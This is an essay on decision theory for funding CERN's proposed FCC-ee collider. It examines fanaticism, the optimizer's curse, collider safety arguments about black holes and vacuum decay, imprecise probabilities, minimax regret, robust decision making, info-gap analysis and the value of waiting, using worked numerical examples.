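Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of a vast payoff to a modest certainty. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that people who reject it can end up with choices that depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. If they put a ceiling on the total value of history, for example, how much value can still be added depends on how well the Egyptians lived. A finance minister presumably doesn't want that to affect whether to fund a collider.

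Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men ignore. But sensible people routinely act on smaller chances. They fasten their seat belts for a short car journey, even though the risk of dying on it is well below one in a million. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds the examples of voting and building safer nuclear reactors.

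If a rule ignores chances below some threshold, its answer depends on how the chances are grouped. The risk of a crash may be too small to count on one drive but large enough over a lifetime of driving. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a collider leads to something transformative counts under many thresholds. If a physicist splits it into a million specific discoveries at one in a billion each, every one falls below the threshold and the rule ignores the whole benefit, though nothing about the collider has changed.

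A third response is to keep using expected value but doubt the estimates that go into it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes what happens when someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased but typically off by 1 billion francs in either direction, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 billion. Whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With a hundred such projects, the average rises to 2.5 billion. The proposal with the largest estimated payoff is therefore likely to be the one whose payoff is most overestimated.

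The remedy, as Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, explains, is to start with a prior, meaning a view of what such projects are usually worth, and to move each estimate towards it, as Kahneman and Tversky proposed for experts' forecasts. If the values of projects and the errors both follow bell curves, then

adjusted value = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average), with w = σ² / (σ² + s²),

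where σ is how much projects typically differ from the average and s is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose projects of this size are worth 20 billion francs on average and typically differ from that by 20 billion. A supporter then estimates a collider's value at 20 trillion, with a typical error just as large. The weight w is about one in a million, so the adjusted value is 20.02 billion. The 20 trillion estimate has added 20 million.

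This is the most practical of the responses, because it distinguishes between a speculative figure and a well-supported one. Its weakness is that it assumes a bell curve, which makes a project a thousand times better than average practically impossible. The patents and start-ups suggest that such projects are possible. A prior with a fatter tail would shrink the estimate much less, so people who disagree about the tail will also disagree about the adjusted value.

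The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. Harris, in a *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, describes a choice between giving £1,500 for mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, and giving it to a project meant to let valuable lives continue indefinitely in computer simulations, which will almost certainly fail. If the second has the higher expected value, a fanatic gives to the second. Wilkinson recognizes that this sounds implausible but thinks the alternatives are worse.

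Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to find a satisfactory way to weigh small chances of enormous payoffs. Suppose a benefit of 1 billion francs is certain, and a trade would multiply it by ten while reducing the chance of getting it by 0.1% of its current value. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 20,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. Anyone who thinks every trade made things better has to prefer the last gamble to the certain billion, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. They call refusing one of the trades timid, because it means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to reject the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

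The paradox is a good reason not to dismiss the collider argument as silly. But it doesn't help CERN much, because a government that accepted reckless trades would have no reason to accept them only for colliders.

### Other projects can claim the same jackpot

Fusion, new materials and brain research might all transform civilisation too, and so might a field that nobody has heard of yet. Each has some chance of doing so, and its payoff has no known limit. If that were enough to justify spending any amount on one of them, it would justify the same for all of them, and a government with a limited budget could not use the argument to choose between them.

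When two possible payoffs are the same size, the more probable one has the higher expected value. Suppose the FCC-ee has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a payoff of 20 trillion francs, and other research costing the same has a 1.1-in-a-million chance of leading to an equal payoff. The expected value is 20 million francs for the collider and 22 million for the other research, so choosing the collider sacrifices 2 million francs in expected value. If both payoffs were a thousand times larger, that loss would be a thousand times larger too. If both options have infinite expected value, subtracting one from the other cannot show which is better, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

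Supporters can reply that colliders explore the basic laws of nature, and that a new understanding of those laws would open possibilities no other field could. That may be true, but they need evidence that colliders offer better odds or larger payoffs than other research. The record so far isn't encouraging, because no particle discovered at a collider has had a practical use.

### Counting disasters in the same way

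A collider that might do unlimited good might also do unlimited harm. Physicists have written safety reports on three possible disasters. The collisions might create a microscopic black hole that slowly swallows the Earth. They might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which could convert ordinary nuclei into more strange matter. If empty space isn't in its lowest-energy state, they might also trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of the lower state could expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

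The question became public in 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven in the United States. The laboratory asked four physicists for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that known physical laws "firmly excluded" all three scenarios. It also used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, to set upper limits on the danger from strangelets. In a separate paper, Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to set an upper limit on that danger of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life.

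Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 deaths. He thinks the US government would clearly never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a risk at that limit couldn't be acceptable either. By the same calculation, the most cautious limit in the Brookhaven report gave 60,000 deaths. In the report's first version, this limit was ten times higher, about one in 10,000, and the physicists described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected.

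He also asked what level of risk would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste aim to keep the risk of killing about five people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²².

The American judge Richard Posner did a similar calculation in dollars in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion and supposed that RHIC had a one-in-10-million chance of causing it each year. The expected loss would then be $60 million a year, which would turn RHIC's assumed net benefit into a loss. Posner's odds were as arbitrary as any in the jackpot argument. At Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the expected loss would be 60 cents a year.

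Kent says that the limits for RHIC were upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. A limit of 2 in 100 million means only that the evidence from stars can't rule out a risk that small, and if present theory is correct, the true risk is zero. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had found several hypothetical loopholes in the evidence from the Moon and stars, but none in the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

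### The evidence from cosmic rays and stars

The safety evidence for the LHC is much stronger. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report for CERN, calculate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. Across the visible universe, the equivalent of about 10³¹ programmes has taken place without destroying the stars. They also report that strangelets, if they exist, should be rarer at the LHC than at RHIC, which is consistent with the particles measured at RHIC.

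A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates moves very fast and might pass through the Earth. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and CERN acknowledges that the new particles tend to move more slowly. A black hole made at the LHC could therefore, in principle, stay inside the Earth.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this by assuming that the usual defence fails and that any black holes the LHC made would not evaporate. Under Einstein's theory of gravity alone, the LHC couldn't make black holes. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. Even then, almost all physicists expect the black holes to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s.

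Most such black holes would start with an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived, so they must be harmless. Neutral ones might pass through, but a white dwarf or a neutron star, the dense remains of a dead star, would stop them. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

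The question hardly arises for the FCC-ee, since its collisions would have a small fraction of the LHC's energy. The FCC-hh would go well beyond the LHC's energy, and cosmic rays that match it are much rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, repeated the test for a proton collider of that energy. They completely excluded stable charged black holes. They could not exclude neutral ones if Hawking radiation fails, space-time has six dimensions (or five, in a finely tuned version), and the energy at which gravity becomes strong lies between 7.3 TeV and at most about 14 TeV. Even then, most of the black holes would escape from the Earth, and one that stayed would take at least hundreds of thousands of years to destroy it.

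*Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) gives twice as many collisions for the FCC-hh as Sokolov and Pshirkov assumed, so the number of black holes in the gap would roughly double, which changes little. Better measurements of cosmic rays could close the gap, and there are decades to make them before the machine could start.

Vacuum decay looks even less likely. According to *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023), it would take about a thousand very energetic Higgs bosons in the same place at once, and the chance that a collision produces them shrinks exponentially with their number. Cosmic rays with far more energy than the FCC-hh have also collided countless times without triggering it.

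### When the safety argument might be wrong

A physicist who calculates that a disaster has odds of one in a billion has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report gives odds of one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

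Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The paper by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each adds up to 0.3%. Errors have been reported in research on this subject too. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noticed that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, because nobody would be around to record its destruction, and used the ages of planets to correct for this. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that their correction contained a fundamental error. Kent's own paper misquoted one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, and he corrected it twelve years later.

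So nobody should quote extremely small odds as the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such figures may follow from the physics, but they can't include the chance that the physics is wrong.

Ord and colleagues go further and doubt that the LHC's safety report was enough on its own. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it is too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument.

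The argument for it is fairly good, though. A mistake in a proof that the Earth is safe doesn't put the Earth in danger. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need extra dimensions of a suitable size, Hawking radiation would have to fail, the black holes would have to lose their charge, and astronomers would have to be wrong about white dwarfs. Ord and colleagues themselves praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. The real arguments share some assumptions, so that figure is too low, but 0.15% still looks far too high for the remaining risk. The bias that Tegmark and Bostrom found doesn't affect the white dwarf evidence either, since people on Earth could survive to see that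 some white dwarfs were missing.

A better criticism is that Brookhaven and CERN chose the physicists who wrote their safety reports. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed experts and found that some physicists refused to answer because they feared headlines about dangerous experiments. It speculates that some who did answer may have leaned towards low estimates for the same reason. Ord and colleagues recommend a second team to argue that the experiment is dangerous. For the FCC-hh, such a team would cost almost nothing compared with the machine.

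### Weighing speculative gains against speculative losses

When Kent multiplied the risk limit by the world's population, Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told New Scientist that the calculation was "absurd". But the jackpot argument also relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number, so someone who rejects the method for disasters can't use it for discoveries.

It is consistent to count the gains and dismiss the disasters if the evidence for them differs, and to some extent it does. Cosmic rays and white dwarfs provide direct evidence that high-energy collisions don't destroy planets. The size of the feared loss doesn't cancel that evidence, just as the size of the mugger's promise doesn't make him honest. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two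 fears cancel out. The same reasoning applies to benefits that nobody can describe, since they might come from building the collider or from spending the money on something else.

However, the evidence from stars shows only that the collisions are safe, not what people would do with the knowledge. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. If new physics could provide a new source of energy, it could presumably also provide a new weapon. Both possibilities are present in Strumia's speculation that people might one day use a far more powerful collider to trigger vacuum decay on purpose, control the bubble and extract energy from it.

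Kent answers that anyone who thinks science has done more good than harm can reasonably expect the same of future discoveries. Most people would probably agree. But the expected value then depends on the difference between two guesses, the chance of a huge gain and the chance of a huge loss. A one-in-a-million chance that a collider produces a gain of 20 trillion francs has an expected value of 20 million francs. Including a 0.9-in-a-million chance of an equal loss reduces that to 2 million francs, and raising the chance of loss to 1.1 in a million makes it negative.

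## Choosing when no probabilities can be agreed

A collider's expected value can depend on the difference between two guesses, so some theorists propose decision rules that don't require a single probability. These rules use a range of probabilities or none at all, but different rules can lead to opposite choices from the same facts.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

Like Frank Knight, the economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that the odds can be calculated in every situation. In 1921 he denied that every probability has a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave examples such as the price of copper in twenty years and the date when a new invention will become obsolete, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so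 they behave as if they had calculated the odds.

The best-known argument for this view is in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). People bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Given a choice between a bet on red and a bet on black, most people choose red. Given a choice between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls are one of those two colours. But the first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no set of probabilities fits both. Ellsberg tried the bets on leading theorists, and several, including Leonard Savage, kept to these choices even after thinking them over, although the choices violate Savage's own axioms of rational choice.

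The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions experiments in which this pattern was less common than people usually assume. It also describes another explanation for the pattern, that people suspect whoever offers a bet knows something they don't. That suspicion doesn't apply to uncertainty about nature, but a finance minister might reasonably have it about the people proposing a collider.

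Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that every choice implies a probability anyway. Suppose a government can build a collider or spend the same money on other research. The invented figures below are net benefits in billions of francs.

| | Much to find | Nothing to find |
|---|---|---|
| Build the collider | +100 | −15 |
| Fund other research | +5 | +5 |

If p is the probability that there is much to find, building has an expected value of

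100p − 15(1 − p) = 115p − 15.

This is more than 5 when p is above 20/115, or about 17%. A government that builds is therefore acting as if p were at least 17%, and one that refuses as if p were at most 17%. Bayesians would rather state the number openly so that others can challenge it. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes the philosopher John Broome's similar advice on climate policy, which is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

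In a letter that Gelman (2009) published on his statistics blog, a reader quotes a theorem by Abraham Wald in support of the Bayesians. Roughly, if no other rule does better in every possible situation, a decision rule makes the same choices as maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities. But the theorem doesn't help anyone find the right set. A government could satisfy it with a p of either 16% or 18%, which lead to opposite decisions.

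Opponents answer that a choice reveals less than Bayesians think. A minister facing a deadline will choose even with no settled view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to tell indecision from indifference. If the minister thought the two options exactly equal, adding a small bonus to either one, say a million francs, would be enough to make the minister prefer it. If the bonus makes no difference, the minister is undecided, and 17% doesn't describe the minister's beliefs. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further and argues that it is a mistake to state a precise probability on thin evidence, because the evidence doesn't support that precision.

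The 17% figure is still useful because people who can't agree on a probability might agree on whether it is above or below 17%. They probably couldn't for the FCC-ee, since the invented low and high forecasts of a discovery discussed earlier, 1% and 48%, fall on either side of that figure.

### Rules that need no probabilities

The most cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Building could lose 15 billion and other research always gains 5 billion, so maximin leads to other research. The choice would be the same if the possible gain from building were 100,000 billion instead of 100 billion, so the jackpot argument has no effect under this rule. But a government that always followed maximin would never fund research that might fail when it could choose a safe alternative.

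Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, a rule that picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state of the world. If there is much to find, a government that funded other research gets 5 instead of 100, a regret of 95. If there is nothing to find, a government that built the collider loses 15 instead of gaining 5, a regret of 20. The rule therefore favours building.

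Now suppose someone points out a third possibility, in which the collider finds nothing and the other research leads to a breakthrough worth 200 billion.

| | Much to find | Nothing to find | Breakthrough elsewhere | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the collider | +100 | −15 | −15 | 215 |
| Fund other research | +5 | +5 | +200 | 95 |

Minimax regret now favours other research, although nobody has learned anything new about the collider. A supporter could reverse the result again by adding a fourth state in which the collider's discoveries are worth 400 billion, since the largest regret for other research would then be 395 billion. The result depends on which states people list, and they can't list outcomes they haven't thought of.

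An unlikely state has little effect on an expected-value calculation. If the breakthrough elsewhere has a 1% chance, the probability that there is much to find must be about 19% to justify building, only slightly more than the 17% needed without that chance. Minimax regret gives the breakthrough full weight however unlikely it is.

Treating all the listed states as equally likely, as people sometimes do to avoid the problem, makes the result depend on how the analyst divides the states. With two states, building has an expected value of 42.5 billion, far more than other research. If the analyst splits "nothing to find" into five states, one for each kind of particle that might be missing, the expected value of building falls to 4.2 billion, less than that of other research.

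British energy planners have used minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". Dent, French and Zachary warn in *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for the energy regulator Ofgem, that the method's results depend entirely on the chosen scenarios, and usually on a few extreme ones. Analysts far removed from the decision may have added those scenarios just to cover a wide enough range. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) proves that if the cost curves are convex, two extreme scenarios essentially determine the result.

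Supporters of the rule consider it objective because nobody has to say how likely each scenario is. Dent and colleagues answer that planners use their views about likelihood anyway when they decide which scenarios to include. That seems right, and it makes the rule a poor choice for colliders, where people know least about the extreme scenarios.

### A range instead of a single number

A less drastic approach is to keep probabilities but allow a range of them. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities and often compare them to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. In Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their figures for black run from zero to two thirds. An analyst calculates each option's expected value using each member's probabilities, then applies a rule to the results to choose between the options. When new evidence arrives, each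 member updates separately.

If the committee's estimates of p run from 1% to 48%, the expected value of building runs from −13.9 billion to +40.2 billion francs, compared with 5 billion for other research. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss several rules for such cases.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Allow any option that is best for at least one member | Either option |
| Allow only an option that is best for every member | Neither option |
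| Choose the option with the highest minimum expected value | Other research |
| Choose by a weighted average of the minimum and maximum | Building, if the maximum gets more than 35% of the weight |

They object that these rules give too much power to one or two members, often the most extreme, and ignore what most of the committee thinks. But all four rules agree whenever the whole range is on one side of 17%. If every credible estimate were between 20% and 48%, the rules would all favour building, and if every estimate were between 1% and 15%, they would all favour other research. Physicists would therefore only have to rule out the estimates on one side of the threshold, without agreeing on a number.

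Critics also argue that imprecise probabilities can lead people to pass up free money. Chandler examines an objection of this kind by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone puts the chance that a certain particle exists between 10% and 80%. One bet wins 15 francs if the particle exists and loses 10 if it doesn't. A second bet, offered straight afterwards, wins 15 francs if it doesn't exist and loses 10 if it does. Each bet has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so a cautious person may refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a profit of 5 francs. The usual reply is that people who know both bets are coming should judge them together. This reply is only partly convincing, because governments often don't know what they will be offered next.

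New information can also widen the range, an effect called dilation. Suppose the same person tosses a fair coin without looking at it. Someone who knows whether the particle exists looks at the coin and says only that either it landed heads and the particle exists, or it landed tails and the particle doesn't. The probability of heads was 50%, but now it equals the probability that the particle exists, which could be anything from 10% to 80%. A cautious person about to bet on the coin might prefer not to hear this. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* discusses a principle that conflicts with this preference, that people should always wait for free and relevant information before deciding. Defenders of using ranges answer that the statement ties the coin to something unknown, so it is right to become less sure about the coin.

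A commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* prefers to give one probability and say how easily new evidence would change it. A physicist might give the collider a 20% chance of finding something but expect the next few years of LHC results to halve or double that figure. A minister would then know how fragile the estimate is, but would still base the decision on the 20%.

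### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that governments ask which choices made today would work reasonably well in many different futures, instead of asking what the future will bring. They developed this approach, called robust decision making, at RAND, an American research organisation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that analysts run their models many times to find out when a plan fails, rather than to describe one most likely future.

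Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. The steps were roughly these:

1. They built a computer model in which many different people and firms choose how to use energy and affect the economy.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
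3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input and used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations, each representing a possible future.
4. They varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every future.
5. They looked for the conditions that favoured each policy. The combined policy was better if severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.
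6. They searched the remaining possibilities for counterexamples, which analysts can use to improve the policies and start again.

The main criticism of this method is that it relies on unstated probabilities. A policy that works in 900 of 1,000 futures looks better than one that works in 600 only if the futures are about equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for analysts who count probability estimates instead of futures. None of the estimates has to be the true one, so giving them equal weight doesn't mean treating each as equally likely to be right. The reply fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

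Lempert and his co-workers also say that the method is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, not to pick a winner. That answers much of the criticism, but decision-makers still have to choose which futures to take seriously, and they will probably do so by judging which are likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why an option should only have to do well enough, instead of being the best. Suppose every credible probability gets one vote, and 60% of the votes go to a collider and 40% to other research. If someone proposes a second, almost identical collider, the 60% may split evenly between the two colliders, and other research wins. Letting each voter approve every acceptable option prevents this. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and the method's developers leave that to the user.

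The method is too new for anyone to know whether it leads to better long-term decisions. Dent and colleagues think it differs from ordinary scenario analysis mostly in emphasis. They think it mainly saves effort, because analysts can drop weak options early, and they note that it can reveal possibilities nobody had considered.

### A small robust analysis of the FCC-ee

Four disputed figures from the FCC-ee's cost-benefit study are enough for a simple example. Each can take one of two values, which gives 16 possible futures:

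- The investment costs what CERN expects, or 36% more, the average overrun for tunnels.
- Supplier profits are 9.57 billion francs, or 1.25 billion with the LHC study's profit margin.
- Free software is worth 4.38 billion, or nothing.
- Former trainees' extra pay is worth 4.99 billion, or 1.7 billion if the premium is only 2%.

If the discoveries are worth nothing, the net present value (NPV) ranges from minus 15.7 billion to plus 3.95 billion francs and is positive in three of the 16 futures. The table shows how many futures have a positive NPV if the discoveries and all their later uses have a higher present value.

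| Value of discoveries | High supplier profits (8 futures) | Low supplier profits (8 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| 5 billion | 7 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 8 | 4 |
| 16 billion | 8 | 8 |

An analyst could report that, with CERN's figure for supplier profits, the collider pays for itself in all eight futures if the discoveries are worth at least 7.4 billion francs. With the lower figure, the discoveries would have to be worth between 4.4 and 15.7 billion, depending on the other three inputs. This would also show that supplier profits deserve more study, which economists can do with company records.

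The 16 futures aren't equally likely, so a surplus in three of them doesn't mean a 19% chance of a surplus. Valuing the software at nothing, for example, is a harsh assumption. A full analysis would cover thousands of futures and also vary the discount rate, the length of any delays, the chance that another experiment finds new particles first, and the benefits of spending the money elsewhere. Above all, it would compare the FCC-ee with other options, such as the reduced version, a different collider or other research at the same cost.

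### How wrong the best estimate can be

Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it from work on the reliability of mechanical structures. *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) describes two quantities that the analyst calculates. Robustness is the largest error a plan can tolerate and still meet a minimum requirement. Opportuneness, explained in Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, is how far the estimate would have to be wrong in the right direction for a plan to bring a windfall.

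If the best estimate of p in the original two-state table is 30%, building has an expected value of 19.5 billion francs. If the government's only requirement is not to lose money on average, p can fall to 13% before building fails to meet it, which gives a robustness of 17 percentage points. A windfall, set at an expected value of 50 billion francs, would require a p of about 57%, which is 27 points above the estimate.

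Which option is more robust depends on how large a return the government needs. Other research always yields 5 billion, so if the government needs 5 billion or less, that option is enough however wrong the estimate of p is. If the government needs 10 billion, other research always falls short, while building the collider still meets the requirement if the estimate of p is off by no more than about 8 percentage points.

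The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a long-standing critic of info-gap, argues in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010) that the method can't deal with the severe uncertainty it was designed for. The analysis works outward from a best estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. The result depends on that estimate, and people can't agree on it. A physicist who starts from 5% instead of 30% finds that building already fails the requirement, so its robustness is zero.

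Supporters can reply that the analysis can consider errors of any size. But it stops at the first failure, so an option that fails close to the estimate and does well everywhere else gets a low score. A government could sensibly repeat the analysis from several starting estimates, but the method would then be much like robust decision making.

Sniedovich also regards info-gap robustness as a version of maximin. In *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, he reports Ben-Haim's answer that users of the two methods behave differently. A maximin user has to decide what the worst case is, while an info-gap user has to decide what outcome is good enough. This difference matters in practice even if the mathematics is the same, since a finance minister may find it easier to name an acceptable loss than the worst thing that could happen.

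The way analysts measure error also matters, as the philosopher Jan Sprenger points out in a passage quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011). Suppose the collider's chance of success is estimated at 30% and must be at least 13%, while a rival project's chance is estimated at 10% and must be at least 3%. The collider can tolerate the larger error in percentage points, 17 against 7, but the rival can tolerate the larger error as a ratio, because its estimate can be too high by a factor of 3.3, against 2.3 for the collider.

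### What funders and official guidance do

There is no well-known case of a funder using any of these methods to decide on a large research facility, although one may have done so without publishing the analysis. The closest example comes from energy research. In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo consider how to divide a research budget among energy technologies when experts disagree about their prospects. They discard any combination of projects that another combination beats under every expert's probabilities, then look for projects that appear in all the remaining combinations. This works well for a budget that can fund many projects, but a collider is a single large project that can't be divided into smaller ones.

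UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has paid for two networks of researchers who study decisions under uncertainty, according to its *Decision-making under uncertainty networks*. At the World Bank, Bonzanigo and Kalra reviewed the economic analysis of ten of the bank's projects and found that none tested the options over the full range of possible futures. They then applied robust decision making to a 2006 project to show how analysts could run such a test.

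Official guidance on benefits that nobody can price is less ambitious but more useful. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) sets the rules for assessing public spending in Britain. It doesn't bind the CERN Council, but it would be relevant to any British decision to pay more for the FCC-ee. If a project's main benefits can't be valued in money, *The Green Book* recommends estimating only the costs in money and comparing different ways to achieve the same goal. The government usually assesses defence spending this way.

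This is harder for colliders because different machines produce different knowledge. Even two machines that study the Higgs boson can be hard to compare. The LHC has already produced more Higgs bosons than the FCC-ee would, but the debris from proton collisions hides most of them, so counting Higgs bosons per franc would make the wrong machine look better.

*The Green Book* also suggests working out the break-even value of an unpriced benefit, which it calls a switching value, and then saying whether past evidence makes that value likely. For the FCC-ee, the robust analysis above gives switching values from zero to 15.7 billion francs. Past evidence is little help, so ministers would have to decide whether they are willing to pay that much.

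HM Treasury says a project with a benefit-cost ratio below 1 can still be good value if its unpriced benefits are large enough, though it should face rigorous scrutiny. The Treasury also tells analysts not to use these ratios to compare projects with different goals, so a ratio of 1.2 for a collider and 2 for a railway wouldn't settle which to fund. Because the guidance normally counts only benefits to people living in the United Kingdom, the calculation would leave out most of the value of knowledge that the whole world shares.

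HM Treasury warns that some advanced methods can introduce "spurious accuracy" because they require analysts to estimate the probabilities of different scenarios. Projects that last beyond 2040 must be tested against at least 2°C and 4°C of global warming, scenarios to which it says nobody can assign probabilities. A government could treat a collider the same way, requiring one case for a future with major discoveries and another for a future with none. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* says the Treasury has also promised better guidance on projects meant to bring transformational change, after a review found the existing guidance ineffective.

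## Waiting, building in stages and spending the money elsewhere

Most of the rules above cover only two options, building the collider or not building it. The governments on the CERN Council could also wait until they know more, build a cheaper machine, build the same machine in stages, or spend the money on something else.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving wild land and developing it. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value because the government can act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. The LHC study later gave the term a different meaning.

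A collider is irreversible in much the same way, since nobody can get back the money spent on a tunnel. Suppose, with invented figures in billions of francs, that building yields +100 with probability 0.2 and −15 otherwise. Building now is worth

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 15 = 8.

Suppose also that waiting ten years would reveal whether the collider would bring the gain or the loss. The government would then build only if it expected the gain, so waiting would remove the possible loss and postpone the possible gain. At 2.8%, the discount rate in the FCC-ee study, a value ten years away is divided by 1.32, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 100 / 1.32, or about 15. But if the government can find out only by building, waiting just delays the same gamble by ten years, which reduces its value from 8 to 8 / 1.32, or about 6.

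The quasi-option value is the difference in value between those two kinds of waiting, about 9 billion. Waiting is worthwhile only when the information comes from somewhere other than the collider.

Even then, someone has to pay to keep the expertise. Waiting to learn the truth is worth 7.2 billion more than building now, which would cover about 0.83 billion a year for ten years. That is more than half of CERN's annual budget of 1.4 billion, so in this example there is plenty of money to keep a team together.

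Real information is less complete. Suppose the delay lets another experiment finish. If there is much to find, that experiment sees a sign of it with probability h, and if there is nothing to find, it sees nothing. A negative result lowers the chance that there is much to find from 20% to

0.2(1 − h) / (1 − 0.2h).

If h is 0.3, a negative result lowers the probability to 15%. Building has a positive expected value above 13%, so the government would build regardless of the result and would gain nothing by waiting. A negative result changes the decision only if h is above 0.4, and waiting is better than building now only if h is above 0.53.

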